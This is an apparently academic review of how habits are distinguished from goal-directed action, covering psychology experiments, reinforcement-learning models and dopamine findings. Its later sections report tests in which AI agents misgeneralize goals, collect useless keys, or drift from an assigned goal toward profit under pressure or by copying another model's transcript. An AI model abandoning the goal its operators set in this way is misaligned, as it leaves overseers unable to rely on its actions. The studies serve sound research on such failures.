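*A Goal-Directed Account of Action Slips* (Buabang and colleagues, 2023) still describes such errors in terms of goals, attributing them to reliance on old contingencies. On this account, the person wants to be correct throughout, but an outdated belief about which key is correct comes to mind first. Key-swapping tests can't rule this out, because they change only the means, not the goal. Devaluing the outcome under time pressure would be a better test, since someone who acts on an outdated belief about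 the keys should still have no use for an outcome she no longer wants. Rafei and colleagues tried this and found little sign of habit, though people could play safe by not responding. In the alien task, people could not play safe like this, and practice did make switching harder. That favours Wood, Mazar and Neal, subject to the doubt about starting points. A critic could still suppose that people were slow to update the value of gold as well as the use of the keys.

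The effect of unrewarded repetition raises a different difficulty for the view that habits serve goals. People in that task became more likely to choose an option because they had often chosen it on instruction, even though they never gained anything from it. One could say that they had acquired a goal of being consistent or saving effort. If so, changing that goal should make the preference disappear.

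The two sides differ less over ordinary behaviour than their papers' titles suggest. Both can accept that a woman cycles to work because she wants to get there, and that she does not think about this at each corner. They disagree about why she turns toward the office on a morning when she means to go to the dentist. The laboratory evidence supports the view that a trained response can override a person's goal for about half a second. But she may ride several streets the wrong way, and no experiment here has shown what keeps the error going for that long. She may not be thinking about where she is going, and so continue until something reminds her of the dentist.

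## What a habit stores, according to computational models

If an agent keeps performing an action after the reward has lost its worth, it must be relying on something it learned earlier and has not revised. Psychologists usually describe this as a link between a situation and a response. A computational model has to specify more exactly what the agent stores and how each experience changes it. In some models a habit contains a record of past reward, and in others only a record of past behaviour. This difference matters to whether habit is a separate category, because an agent that acts on a record of reward still seems, in some sense, to value what it does.

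### Planning and stored scores

In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that the brain has two ways of estimating how much reward an action will bring. One is model-based control, which predicts the action's possible outcomes and evaluates them at the time of choice. For a single action *a*, the calculation is

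*Q*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* given *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where *P* is the probability that the action leads to outcome *o*, *U* is what that outcome is worth now, and the sum covers all the possible outcomes. If pressing a lever brings a pellet worth 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise brings nothing, pressing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the pellet's worth falls to −5, the next calculation gives −4.5. The agent doesn't have to press the lever again to find this out.

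The other method is model-free control, which keeps a single score for each action in each situation. After each attempt, the agent adjusts the score:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*).

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, a first pellet worth 10 raises a score of 0 to 1, and a second raises it to 1.9. Over many presses the score, called a cached value, settles around the average reward, which is 9 in this example. Since the score contains no information about pellets, an agent that learns elsewhere that pellets are now disgusting still scores pressing at 9. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, compare someone who knows that turning left leads to Cedar Street with someone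 who has learned only that turning left is good.

Both methods become more complicated when a reward requires several actions. A laboratory rat usually has to press a lever and then put its head into a food tray. A model-based agent works through a tree of possible futures, in which each action leads to a new situation with its own choices. A model-free agent avoids this by treating the best score in the next situation as a substitute for the rewards that will come later:

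*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α(*r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where *s*′ is the situation that follows and *a*′ stands for the actions available there.

This shortcut makes early learning slow. Suppose all the rat's scores start at 0. The first pellet raises the score for checking the tray to 1, but the score for pressing stays at 0, because the score for checking the tray was still 0 when the rat pressed. On the second trial, the score for pressing rises to 0.1, a tenth of the score for checking the tray. A model-based rat can work out that pressing is worthwhile after seeing a single press lead to food in the tray.

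### Which controller decides

Daw and colleagues suggest that an animal with both controllers relies on whichever is likely to be more accurate. In their model, each controller estimates an action's value and how uncertain that estimate is, measured by its variance. The agent uses the estimate with the lower variance. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true value, not randomness in the rewards. If a rat knows that a lever produces a reward exactly half the time, it can be certain of the lever's value even though it can't predict whether the next press will be rewarded.

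The model-based controller is more certain at first because it makes better use of each experience. Both controllers improve with practice, but neither becomes completely certain because, in the model, old observations count for less in case the world has changed. Looking ahead also introduces errors, because no brain can examine every possible future, and each extra step adds more errors. Reading off a cached value avoids them. In the simulations, the cached value for pressing the lever eventually became more certain than the model-based estimate, and devaluation then no longer affected pressing.

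Checking the tray was different because it is only one step from the food. Even after long training, the model-based controller's estimates for this action remained more certain than the model-free controller's. The model-based controller also kept control of the lever in a simulation with two actions that earned different foods. The agent had less experience with each action in that simulation, which hurts the model-free controller more. This matches the experiments in which rats with a choice of foods remained goal-directed.

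Impressively, one principle can account for the effects of practice, distance from the reward and choice. But the move from planning to habit depends on assuming that each step of looking ahead adds a certain amount of error, which Daw and colleagues did not measure in animals. They also admit that the evidence about distance is less persuasive than the rest. In the rat experiment they used to illustrate it, the effect was statistically reliable only when they combined the normal rats with two groups that had brain damage.

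Some rats have to taste a devalued food again before they work less for it. The usual explanation is that they must learn they no longer like it. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the taste makes the model-based controller more certain, so that it can take over from the cached value. If so, rats whose caching system does not work should work less for the food without tasting it again, and a finding that they don't would count against the theory.

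### Habits without stored values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, object that a model-free learner is a poor model of habit, because it still chooses by comparing expected rewards. In their alternative, the agent strengthens a response simply by making it. A simple version gives each response in each situation a strength *H* between 0 and 1. When the agent makes the response,

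*H* ← *H* + α(1 − *H*),

and when it does something else in that situation,

*H* ← *H* + α(0 − *H*).

Reward does not appear in either rule. A press that brings poison strengthens the habit as much as a press that brings food.

*Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, explains that such a process can still produce useful behaviour because the habit system learns from everything the agent does, including actions that the goal-directed system chose. A rat that often presses a lever because it wants food will also develop a habit of pressing. In their simulation, action A brings a reward half the time and action B never does, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon prefers B, but the habit system favours A until the agent has been choosing B consistently for some time. The agent's choices depend on a weighted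 combination of the two systems. The weight shifts towards habit as the habit grows stronger, and back towards goal-directed control after the swap.

Miller and colleagues therefore treat model-based and model-free learning as two forms of goal-directed control that use expected reward. They point out that brain damage can separate habits from goal-directed actions quite cleanly, while studies of model-based and model-free learning find activity in largely the same regions, most of which support goal-directed action. Nebe and colleagues note that earlier studies found only small and statistically unreliable associations between people's model-free learning and their insensitivity to devaluation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the usual test of model-free learning keeps changing the rewards, which should discourage habits. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Collingwood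 (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, observes that until recently experimenters and modellers defined habits in fundamentally different ways.

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) provides direct evidence for a process that ignores reward. It analyses seven data sets from 594 people. In six of them, people learned which of three keys went with each picture, and saw after each press whether they were correct. They learned two to six pictures at a time. People can remember what worked for two pictures, but they can't keep everything in mind for six, so a slower kind of learning has to help.

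If this slower learning depended on reward, being told "incorrect" should make people less likely to press the same key for that picture again. Each picture had two wrong keys, so when people made a mistake, Collins could check whether they had previously pressed that key more or less often than the other wrong one. People avoided their earlier mistakes when there were few pictures, but this tendency disappeared with six pictures in four of the five data sets that had that many. In two data sets, people learning many pictures even came to repeat the mistake they had made more often.

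The model that best explained these results combined a fast but limited memory with a slow process that treated "incorrect" exactly like "correct". The slow process could not learn the task alone. In a simulation of a simple choice between two options, it performed at chance because it only repeated what it had already done. But when memory guided some choices, the slow process came to prefer the better option much as a model-free learner would, so the two would be hard to tell apart in many experiments. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* also attributes to memory some of what looks like gradual learning from reward. When people chose repeatedly among four keys for points, the model that best explained their choices replaced the old score of the key just pressed with the latest reward instead of averaging the two.

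Collins's study does not rule out model-free learning. A model that added it as a third process also reproduced the pattern of mistakes, though it fitted the data less well overall. People saw each picture only 10 to 15 times, much less practice than in most experiments on habits. The study is good evidence that repetition can strengthen a response regardless of its result, but it doesn't show that the response would persist after its outcome was devalued.

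### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

A brain that strengthened responses by repetition would need a signal to trigger the strengthening. Dopamine neurons are best known for signalling reward prediction errors, but the value-free rule requires an action prediction error, which is the difference between what the animal did and how strongly its past behaviour in that situation predicted it. In the first rule for *H*, this error is the term (1 − *H*), which is large when the response is new and small once it has become routine.

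*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports evidence for such a signal. Mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, and went to a left or right port for a reward. Dopamine in the tail (the rearmost part) of the striatum rose when the mice turned towards the side opposite the recording site, but hardly responded to the reward or to the sound itself.

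The signal also changed as an action prediction error should. It shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. When the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger signal. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the signal. Dopamine in another part of the striatum did respond to these rewards, as a reward prediction error would.

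To see what the signal does, Greenstreet and colleagues artificially released dopamine in the tail of the striatum as the mice made certain choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make those choices when they heard the same kind of sound. Releasing dopamine when they reached the reward port had no such effect. The mice also neither preferred nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation. So the stimulation seems to have strengthened a response without making anything more attractive to the mice, as one would expect if they were acquiring a habit rather than coming to value the action.

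In the study's simulations, a system that learned only from action prediction errors never mastered the task, but adding it to a system that learned from reward sped up learning. The mice showed a similar division of labour. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect on their choices early in training, and had a consistent effect only once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. Reward apparently has to establish the behaviour before repetition can take over.

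These experiments connect the dopamine signal with repeating a response to a sound, but not yet with continuing after the reward has lost its value. A devaluation test on mice with and without the signal could check this. The same region also responds to threats, and other researchers have proposed that dopamine there encodes errors in predicting them. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw responses to threats, and suggest that these may come from different dopamine cells. Dopamine does seem able to carry signals unrelated to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats also reflected errors in predicting cues that had no value to the animals.

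Repeating past actions may help because a response that does not depend on each recent reward will persist through a run of bad luck. It may also save effort. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a model that learns a simple default way of acting through practice, independently of reward. The default changes whenever its predictions differ from the output of the more flexible part of the system, so it gradually copies the most frequent choices.

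### Four agents and a devalued pellet

The differences between these accounts are easier to see with numbers. Suppose that pressing a lever brings a pellet with probability 0.9, and that illness reduces the pellet's worth from 10 to −5. Consider four agents:

- The model-based agent multiplies the probability of a pellet by what the pellet is worth. It already knows that the pellet is now worth −5. After each press, it moves its estimate of the probability a tenth of the way towards 1 if a pellet arrives, and a tenth of the way towards 0 if not.
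- The cached-value agent has a score of 9 for pressing, and updates it with a learning rate of 0.1.
- The value-free agent has a habit strength of 0.9, and each press moves this a tenth of the way towards 1. Multiplying the strength by 10 puts it on the same scale as the other agents' scores.
- The fourth agent gives each press a terminal value of 9. It doesn't care about the pellets, and can leave them in the tray.

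Each agent gives pressing a score of *D* and doing something else a score of 0, and presses with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.5*D*)). It presses at 99% of its opportunities when *D* is 9 and at 50% when *D* is 0. After devaluation, each agent makes either ten presses that bring nothing or ten presses that each bring a bad pellet. The table gives *D* and, in brackets, the chance that the agent presses at its next opportunity.

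| Agent | Before devaluation | Just after devaluation | After ten unrewarded presses | After ten presses that bring bad pellets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 9.0 (99%) | −4.5 (10%) | −1.6 (31%) | −4.8 (8%) |
| Cached value | 9.0 (99%) | 9.0 (99%) | 3.1 (83%) | −0.1 (49%) |
| Value-free | 9.0 (99%) | 9.0 (99%) | 9.7 (99%) | 9.7 (99%) |
| Terminal value on pressing | 9.0 (99%) | 9.0 (99%) | 9.0 (99%) | 9.0 (99%) |

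Just after devaluation, only the model-based agent has changed its behaviour. The other three are indistinguishable, although they press for quite different reasons.

The cached-value agent slows down over the unrewarded presses, but it would slow down just as much if nobody had devalued the pellet, because a press that brings nothing lowers the score by the same amount in either case. The model-based agent would also be at 83% after ten unrewarded presses if the pellet were still worth 10. With the devalued pellet it is at 31%, which is 52 percentage points lower. It rises from 10% to 31% because it is learning that pressing no longer brings a pellet it dislikes.

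The agents differ more clearly when the pellets are bad. The cached value falls below 0 on the tenth press. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, though, the agent with the cached value would still press 98% of the time after ten bad pellets, much like the value-free agent. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a slow decline which kind of habit an animal has.

Rats cut back quickly when pressing brings food that disgusts them, even after long training. The value-free agent in the table would never do so, but Miller and colleagues don't claim an animal acts from habit alone. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the value-free and model-based scores. It presses 75% of the time just after devaluation and 77% after ten bad pellets, because the growing habit slightly outweighs the growing dislike. If the bad experiences raise the weight of the model-based score to 0.9, it presses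 only 16% of the time. On this account, as on Balleine's, rats stop because control passes back to the goal-directed system, not because they unlearn the habit.

The agent with a terminal value would also behave differently if it had to eat the pellets. Suppose it values pressing at 9 and, like the model-based agent, also takes account of the pellets. When the pellets went bad, its score would fall from 18 to 4.5, and it would press 90% of the time at first and 89% after ten bad pellets. An experimenter might conclude that the agent was partly goal-directed and partly habitual, when it was weighing two things it cared about.

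### Whether a cached value is a terminal value

An agent with a cached value for pressing a lever presses it because pressing has a high score, and it has no information about what pressing leads to. If this lever has a score of 9 and another has a score of 5, the agent will usually give up the second to press the first, even just after the pellets have gone bad. This looks very much like valuing pressing for its own sake.

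Cached values can even make an agent seek out a situation, which a simple link from a situation to a response can't do. A model-free learner passes scores backwards from later actions to earlier ones. Suppose the pellets have gone bad and no longer arrive, and the cached-value agent must now go through a new door to reach the lever, which it presses once per trip. The door's score starts at 0 and rises to about 3.5 after nine or ten trips, because going through the door leads to an action with a high score. At that point the agent would have learned to choose this door 85% of the time over one that led to an empty room, even though pressing the lever no longer brings anything.

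Daw and colleagues mention evidence that animals can learn a new response to a stimulus even after the reward associated with it has been devalued, which suggests that they had cached the stimulus's value. So a rat that learned to push open a heavy door to reach its lever might place terminal value on pressing the lever, or it might have only a cached value for pressing it.

The two would behave differently in a longer experiment. As the unrewarded presses lowered the score for pressing, the score for the door to the lever would fall too, to about 0.3 after 50 trips. The agent would then have almost no preference between the doors. An agent that valued pressing for its own sake would keep choosing the door to the lever.

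The best reason to regard a cached value as an out-of-date estimate of instrumental value is that it can be wrong. A score of 9 is supposed to reflect the reward that pressing brings, and further experience corrects it if it doesn't. An agent that gave pressing a terminal value of 9 would have no reason to revise it after finding that pressing brings no pellets, because that value isn't an estimate of anything. Daw and colleagues say that their two controllers pursue identical ends. On that view, the cached-value agent has the same goals as the model-based agent but worse information about how to achieve them.

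A person with a habit is like someone who keeps a notebook of restaurants rated out of ten, with no comments. He goes to a fish restaurant because he gave it a nine. The cook left last month, but the rating hasn't changed. He doesn't value going there for its own sake, and after a few bad meals he will cross out the nine.

He could also change the mark as soon as he heard about the cook. Balleine and Dezfouli discuss Dyna, a method in which a model-based system trains a model-free one by replaying experiences. If the cached-value agent simulated ten presses with an average result of −4.5, its score would fall from 9 to about 0.2 without any real presses. A cached value therefore goes out of date only if the agent doesn't use the other things it knows to update it.

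The comparison with the notebook is imperfect because the man knows that his marks are about food, whereas the cached-value agent expects a certain amount of reward but no particular thing. The agent therefore represents almost nothing about the end that pressing is supposed to serve. The difference from a terminal value also depends on further learning. If the agent stopped updating its scores, nothing would correct the nine. In this task the agent would then go on pressing exactly as if pressing had a terminal value, and only the history of the score would show that it had begun as an estimate.

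The same uncertainty affects how we interpret human motives. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) applies cached values to generosity, which some researchers explain by the good it does and others by the satisfaction of giving. A woman whose family always praised her for sharing might have a high cached value for sharing, and share with a stranger who will never thank her. She would seem to value sharing for its own sake. One could test this by seeing whether she still shared after years without appreciation.

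While an agent is still learning, it seems better to call a cached value an estimate of instrumental value. Value-free habit is therefore the clearer example of a third category, since its strength doesn't estimate reward. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that such a habit can still be seen as storing the long-term "value" of a response, because the animal usually began repeating it in pursuit of reward. But that describes how the habit began. A habit that started because someone was following instructions would work the same way and contain no record of anything the person had wanted.

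### Stored predictions of where an action leads

An agent can also store something between a full model and a single score. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe the successor representation, which records how often the agent can expect to visit each future state, with later visits counting for less. If *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the expected number of visits to state *s*′ after starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*′) is the reward there, the value of *s* is

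*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) × *R*(*s*′).

The agent learns *M* much like a cached value, by correcting it after each step, but it keeps its predictions separate from the rewards. In the lever example, it would store that a press leads to a pellet with probability 0.9. When the pellet's worth fell to −5, it would immediately calculate a value of −4.5 for pressing and pass the devaluation test.

A successor representation does less well when a route changes. Suppose a rat has learned that the left corridor leads to a room with food and the right corridor to a room with water. An experimenter swaps the two rooms, then places the rat halfway along each corridor and lets it discover where each one now leads. Back at the start, a hungry model-based rat would turn right, because it knows that turning right takes it to the middle of the right corridor, which now leads to food. A rat with a successor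 representation has corrected its predictions for the middle of each corridor, but it still predicts that turning left leads to food. Carvalho and colleagues explain that a successor representation summarizes the individual steps and discards the details. The rat therefore has to travel the whole route again before it can correct its prediction for the first turn.

Passing a devaluation test thus doesn't show that an agent plans each step, and an action based on stored information isn't necessarily a habit. This rat turns left because it expects food there and wants food, so its action is goal-directed by the usual definition, even though its expectation is wrong. The same could be true of the professor who walks to a doorway that builders have closed. He may walk there out of habit, or he may be relying on a stored prediction that this path leads inside. A better test than closing the door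 would be to see whether he still walks there after he loses interest in entering the building.

### Actions chosen as a sequence

Dezfouli and Balleine explain habits differently, as actions that an agent has joined into a sequence and chooses as a whole. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, illustrate this with a regular tea drinker. At first she puts the teabag in the pot, pours in the water and fills the cup as separate actions. With practice these become the single action "make tea". She chooses it because she wants tea, but each step then triggers the next without her evaluating it separately.

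This could explain mistakes that last longer than the half-second slips in laboratory experiments. A woman cycling to the dentist may start the sequence "ride to work" because the first few streets are the same. Each turn then leads to the next, and she may not notice until she sees the office. A goal started the sequence, but her later turns toward the office serve no current goal.

Dezfouli and Balleine also argue that sequences can explain the main evidence that people use model-free learning. That evidence comes from a task in which people choose left or right twice in a row. Pressing left first usually leads to a green screen and pressing right to a yellow one, but one time in five it is the other way round. People then make their second choice and may win money.

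Suppose someone presses left, unexpectedly reaches the yellow screen, presses right and wins. A model-based agent would probably start the next round by pressing right, because that usually leads to yellow. A model-free agent would press left again, because pressing left preceded a reward. People's choices mix the two patterns, and researchers had concluded that people use both kinds of learning.

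But someone who had chosen the sequence "left, then right" as a whole might ignore the colour of the screen in between. She would know only that she had won with this sequence, so she would repeat it. Her choices would look model-free, even though she was choosing among sequences by predicting their results.

Morris and Cushman found a way to distinguish planning with sequences from model-free learning. In the original task, every win ended with the same picture of money, whichever path had led to it. In their version, people won or lost up to five points, which encouraged them to think of each path as having its own ending with a changing value. In simulations of this version, planning with sequences no longer looked like model-free learning. In two experiments, people showed signs of both.

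This is good evidence that sequences don't explain everything, but it doesn't settle what a habit is. Morris and Cushman assume for their study that model-free learning corresponds to habit, and say their results would need reinterpreting if it doesn't. Miller and colleagues could accept the results and count model-free learning as goal-directed. The results are harder to reconcile with those of Collins, who found no sign of model-free learning after accounting for memory. Repetition alone can't explain why people repeat a choice more often after winning than after losing, but a brief memory of what had just won might. The two tasks may also involve different kinds of learning.

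Repetition may help build sequences of actions. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* models a habit as such a sequence and finds that its strength depends only on how often people have performed it, not on reward. A habit can therefore be a sequence without storing value. An agent might join actions through repetition, then choose the whole sequence for the outcome it expects.

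However, an animal can follow a fixed sequence of actions and still be sensitive to devaluation. Yamada and Toda (2023), in *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network*, cite an experiment by Garr and Delamater in which rats developed stereotyped sequences but still responded to changes in the reward. This makes sense if the rats decided whether to start a sequence by considering its outcome. Someone who makes tea without thinking about the steps can still decide not to make any when she isn't thirsty.

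Yamada and Toda propose another way for an unwanted action to continue. In their model, an animal's responses form a network, and the animal takes the shortest path from what it is doing to what it wants to do next. Rewarding the lever press creates more connections between pressing and other responses. After devaluation the animal no longer chooses pressing as a goal, but it may still press on the way from sniffing to grooming, because the shortest path between them now runs through pressing. The simulated animals became more resistant to devaluation as these connections accumulated, and the model reproduced the effects of longer training, reward schedules and choice. It requires only one system, in which the animal always pursues something it wants. To distinguish this from an ordinary habit, an experimenter would have to record what rats do just before and after each press, and check whether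 the presses that continue after devaluation mostly fall between two other activities.

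## Tests on trained AI systems

A learner that stores a single score for each action will keep repeating a rewarded action for a while after the reward loses its value. A neural network trained by a model-free method won't necessarily do this. In model-free training, rewards adjust the network's parameters and the network isn't given a model of its environment, but it may still learn to predict the results of its actions if doing so earns more reward.

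Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence of planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can ruin the level. After the agent had trained for 250 million moves, they used simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity which way the agent would later push a box off each square. The predicted pushes usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect if it was still working on them.

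A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the agent's plans. They built levels with a short path and a long one, added the pattern for "never step here" to the short path, and added the pattern for the first step of the long one. The agent then took the long path in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on which layer of the network they altered. Random patterns of similar size had this effect in about 30% of cases. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56 to 81% of cases, compared with 4 to 32% for random patterns. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines in more detail how an agent of the same design represents its future moves and extends its plan.

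So we can't tell from the training method whether an agent acts from habit, and planning doesn't show that the agent's goal would change with the reward. Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent planning in levels where walls appear or disappear, which changes the route but not the value of filling a target. It is hard to see how they could have changed that value, since the agent sees only the board and has stopped learning. Nothing in their setup corresponds to the injection that makes a rat averse to its pellets.

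Experimenters can more easily change how common objects are. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with many chests and few keys. Opening a chest required a key and earned a reward, while collecting a key earned nothing by itself. In test mazes with many keys and few chests, the agent tended to collect keys it had no use for. Because the mazes varied, it could not have reached the keys by repeating a fixed series of turns. The agent may have come to value keys for their own sake, as Mill's miser values money. But a cached value, meaning a stored estimate of future reward, would produce the same behaviour, because collecting a key in training had usually led to opening a chest.

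### A key with no door to open

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* includes a similar test of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The model moved one square at a time through a maze drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the experimenters removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs.

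About 97% of the agent's moves were the best available. Of its wrong moves, 75% went towards the key, when roughly half might be expected by chance. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67% of runs.

The experimenters suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. This could be interpreted as a habit, but they don't use that term, and it fits only loosely. The model had not practised in these mazes, so removing the door did not devalue anything it had learned to do there. The instructions explained what the key and door symbols meant, and the model may have guessed that a key would turn out to matter, which would be a mistake about means.

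An agent can also make wrong moves in pursuit of the right goal if its map is wrong. To look for such mistakes, the study trained probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of mazes without keys. The better kind of probe identified around 70% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the reconstructed map.

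Mistaken beliefs therefore explain some of the errors, but probably fewer than that figure suggests. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wrong move will sometimes look right on an inaccurate map by chance. In the densest mazes, where this should happen less, the share fell to 37%. The real maze also predicted the model's moves somewhat better overall than the reconstructed one. When the experimenters altered the model's activity at a single layer, its choices did not change, so the link between these internal maps and behaviour is less certain than in the Sokoban agent.

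### An instrumental goal that should end

An agent that pursues a means for a long time might keep pursuing it after it should have stopped. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for early signs of this in language models that managed a portfolio in a simulated stock market. The agent's lasting goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. But it first had to maximise returns until the fund reached $5 billion, which would let the fund make large environmental investments. It then had to put all new money into low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones. Nobody told it when the fund had passed the threshold, so it had to keep checking.

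The instrumental phase lasted 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 simulated quarters. The shortest took about 2,900 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, and the longest about 91,000. The agent then had ten quarters to pursue low emissions. In one version of the experiment, emails and news stories during those quarters put pressure on it to keep seeking profit but never instructed it to.

Arike and colleagues measured drift in two ways. The action score compares the share of available money the agent invested in low-emission stocks with the share the same model invested when it had pursued no other goal first. If those shares are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.2. The inaction score measures what the agent failed to sell. If high-emission stocks make up 35% of its final portfolio and 5% in the comparison run, the score is 0.3. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and drift towards the original goal counts as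 0.

| Model | Drift after the instrumental phase | Goal the model stated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Action score of 0 in all 240 runs; slight inaction drift in the hardest conditions | Never a drifted goal |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Action score near 0 without pressure; inaction score rose with longer phases | Sometimes a mixture of the two goals; under pressure, sometimes profit |
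| GPT-4o | More drift than Haiku on both scores after 32 and 64 quarters without pressure | A drifted goal less often than Haiku |
| GPT-4o mini | Substantial drift after 16 quarters, even without pressure | Under pressure, a drifted goal in a large majority of runs |

Longer phases generally produced more drift, and pressure added to it. Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores. All twenty runs in a condition continued from a single record of the model's instrumental phase, so one odd record could have affected them all.

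The models also drifted when they had not pursued another goal first. When the assigned goal was profit, thirty quarters of pressure towards lower emissions produced action scores of 0.51 to 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 when the goals were reversed. Drift fell sharply when the instructions called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal". These agents had no earlier routine to fall back on, so at least some of the drift must come from persuasion.

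In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Almost none of them drifted under pressure alone. In the test with an instrumental phase, the agent had to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then maximise profit. The newer models consistently recognised that the goal had changed, and most showed little drift by the end. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the main exceptions.

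Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini partway through a run and showed them its record. Several models that had resisted pressure when they started a run from the beginning continued GPT-4o mini's drift. When the record included a 32-quarter instrumental phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of 0 within ten quarters. The others typically put new money into the right stocks but kept the old stocks.

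The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to prioritize insured patients over uninsured ones while under pressure from messages and deaths to treat the sickest first. In the version with an instrumental phase, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

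### Habit, adopted goal or copying

Arike and colleagues describe their experiment as a search for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. But they attribute most of the drift they found to a tendency to continue patterns in the transcript (the record of messages and actions that the model rereads at each step), and they don't call this tendency a habit.

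They reached this view by altering the transcript. In one test, they replaced the instrumental phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift mostly fell well below its earlier level, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies and actions with random strings. The more random strings the transcript contained, the worse the model did afterwards.

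The random strings in the second result had never served any goal, so the result resembles the effect of unrewarded repetition in people and what value-free models of habit describe. But Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. The models most affected by random replies also tended to drift most in the main experiment, though most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

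There are also two good reasons not to call the drift a habit in the usual sense. First, the model's weights did not change during the experiment, and when Arike and colleagues cleared the transcript at the end of the instrumental phase, leaving only the instructions and the portfolio, drift no longer grew with the length of the phase. A person's habit would persist without a record of past behavior. Second, the models in the later study continued routines that they had only seen in a record and had never carried out themselves.

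The case that the models adopted a goal rests mainly on their own statements. Models that drifted more also stated a drifted goal more often. In one run under pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku described both phases correctly and then wrote that it was now maximising performance. However, a model's statements about its goal can continue the pattern of a transcript, just as its trades can.

The trading often doesn't look like the pursuit of an adopted goal. An agent that had come to value profit for its own sake should have put new money into profitable stocks. Haiku hardly did so without outside pressure, even when it failed to sell the old ones. In one GPT-4o run, asking the model about its goal led it to state the right one and then recommend selling the two worst polluters, which it had apparently not been attending to.

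Copying therefore best explains most of the drift after an instrumental phase, though an adopted goal is harder to rule out as an explanation of GPT-4o mini's behaviour under pressure. A clearer test would give a drifted agent a way to make money that doesn't appear in the transcript, such as lending out its cash at interest. An agent that was only copying would have no particular reason to use it.

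### Other reasons to carry on

*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that habit and goal-directed control are hard to tell apart by behaviour alone. Like people who seem to have habits in the laboratory, AI agents can also fail a test in several ways without having a habit.

One is lack of ability. Selling dozens of holdings is harder than buying a few new ones, for example. (Arike and colleagues found that the size of the portfolio made little difference on its own.) Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with ability by testing the parts of a task separately. They then calculate

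goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that contain some error. Random choices would give 15 centimetres on average, and the model's skill at measuring should allow 18. If it builds a tower of 16.5 centimetres, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieved half the improvement over random choice that its skill should allow. Everitt and colleagues found that models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, although they measured well when it was the whole task.

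They also considered using the number of repeated measurements as a sign of persistence. But they warn that a language model can get stuck producing the same output, so the count cannot separate "habitual" (their word) from deliberate behaviour. For example, a model that measures a block forty times may be thorough or stuck in a loop.

The agents may also have misread their instructions. In some of Menon and colleagues' runs, agents described the right goal but still scored above 0, apparently because the prompt did not make clear that "the entire budget" included stocks they already held. When the experimenters clarified this, GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to near-perfect adherence, but most other models improved slightly or not at all.

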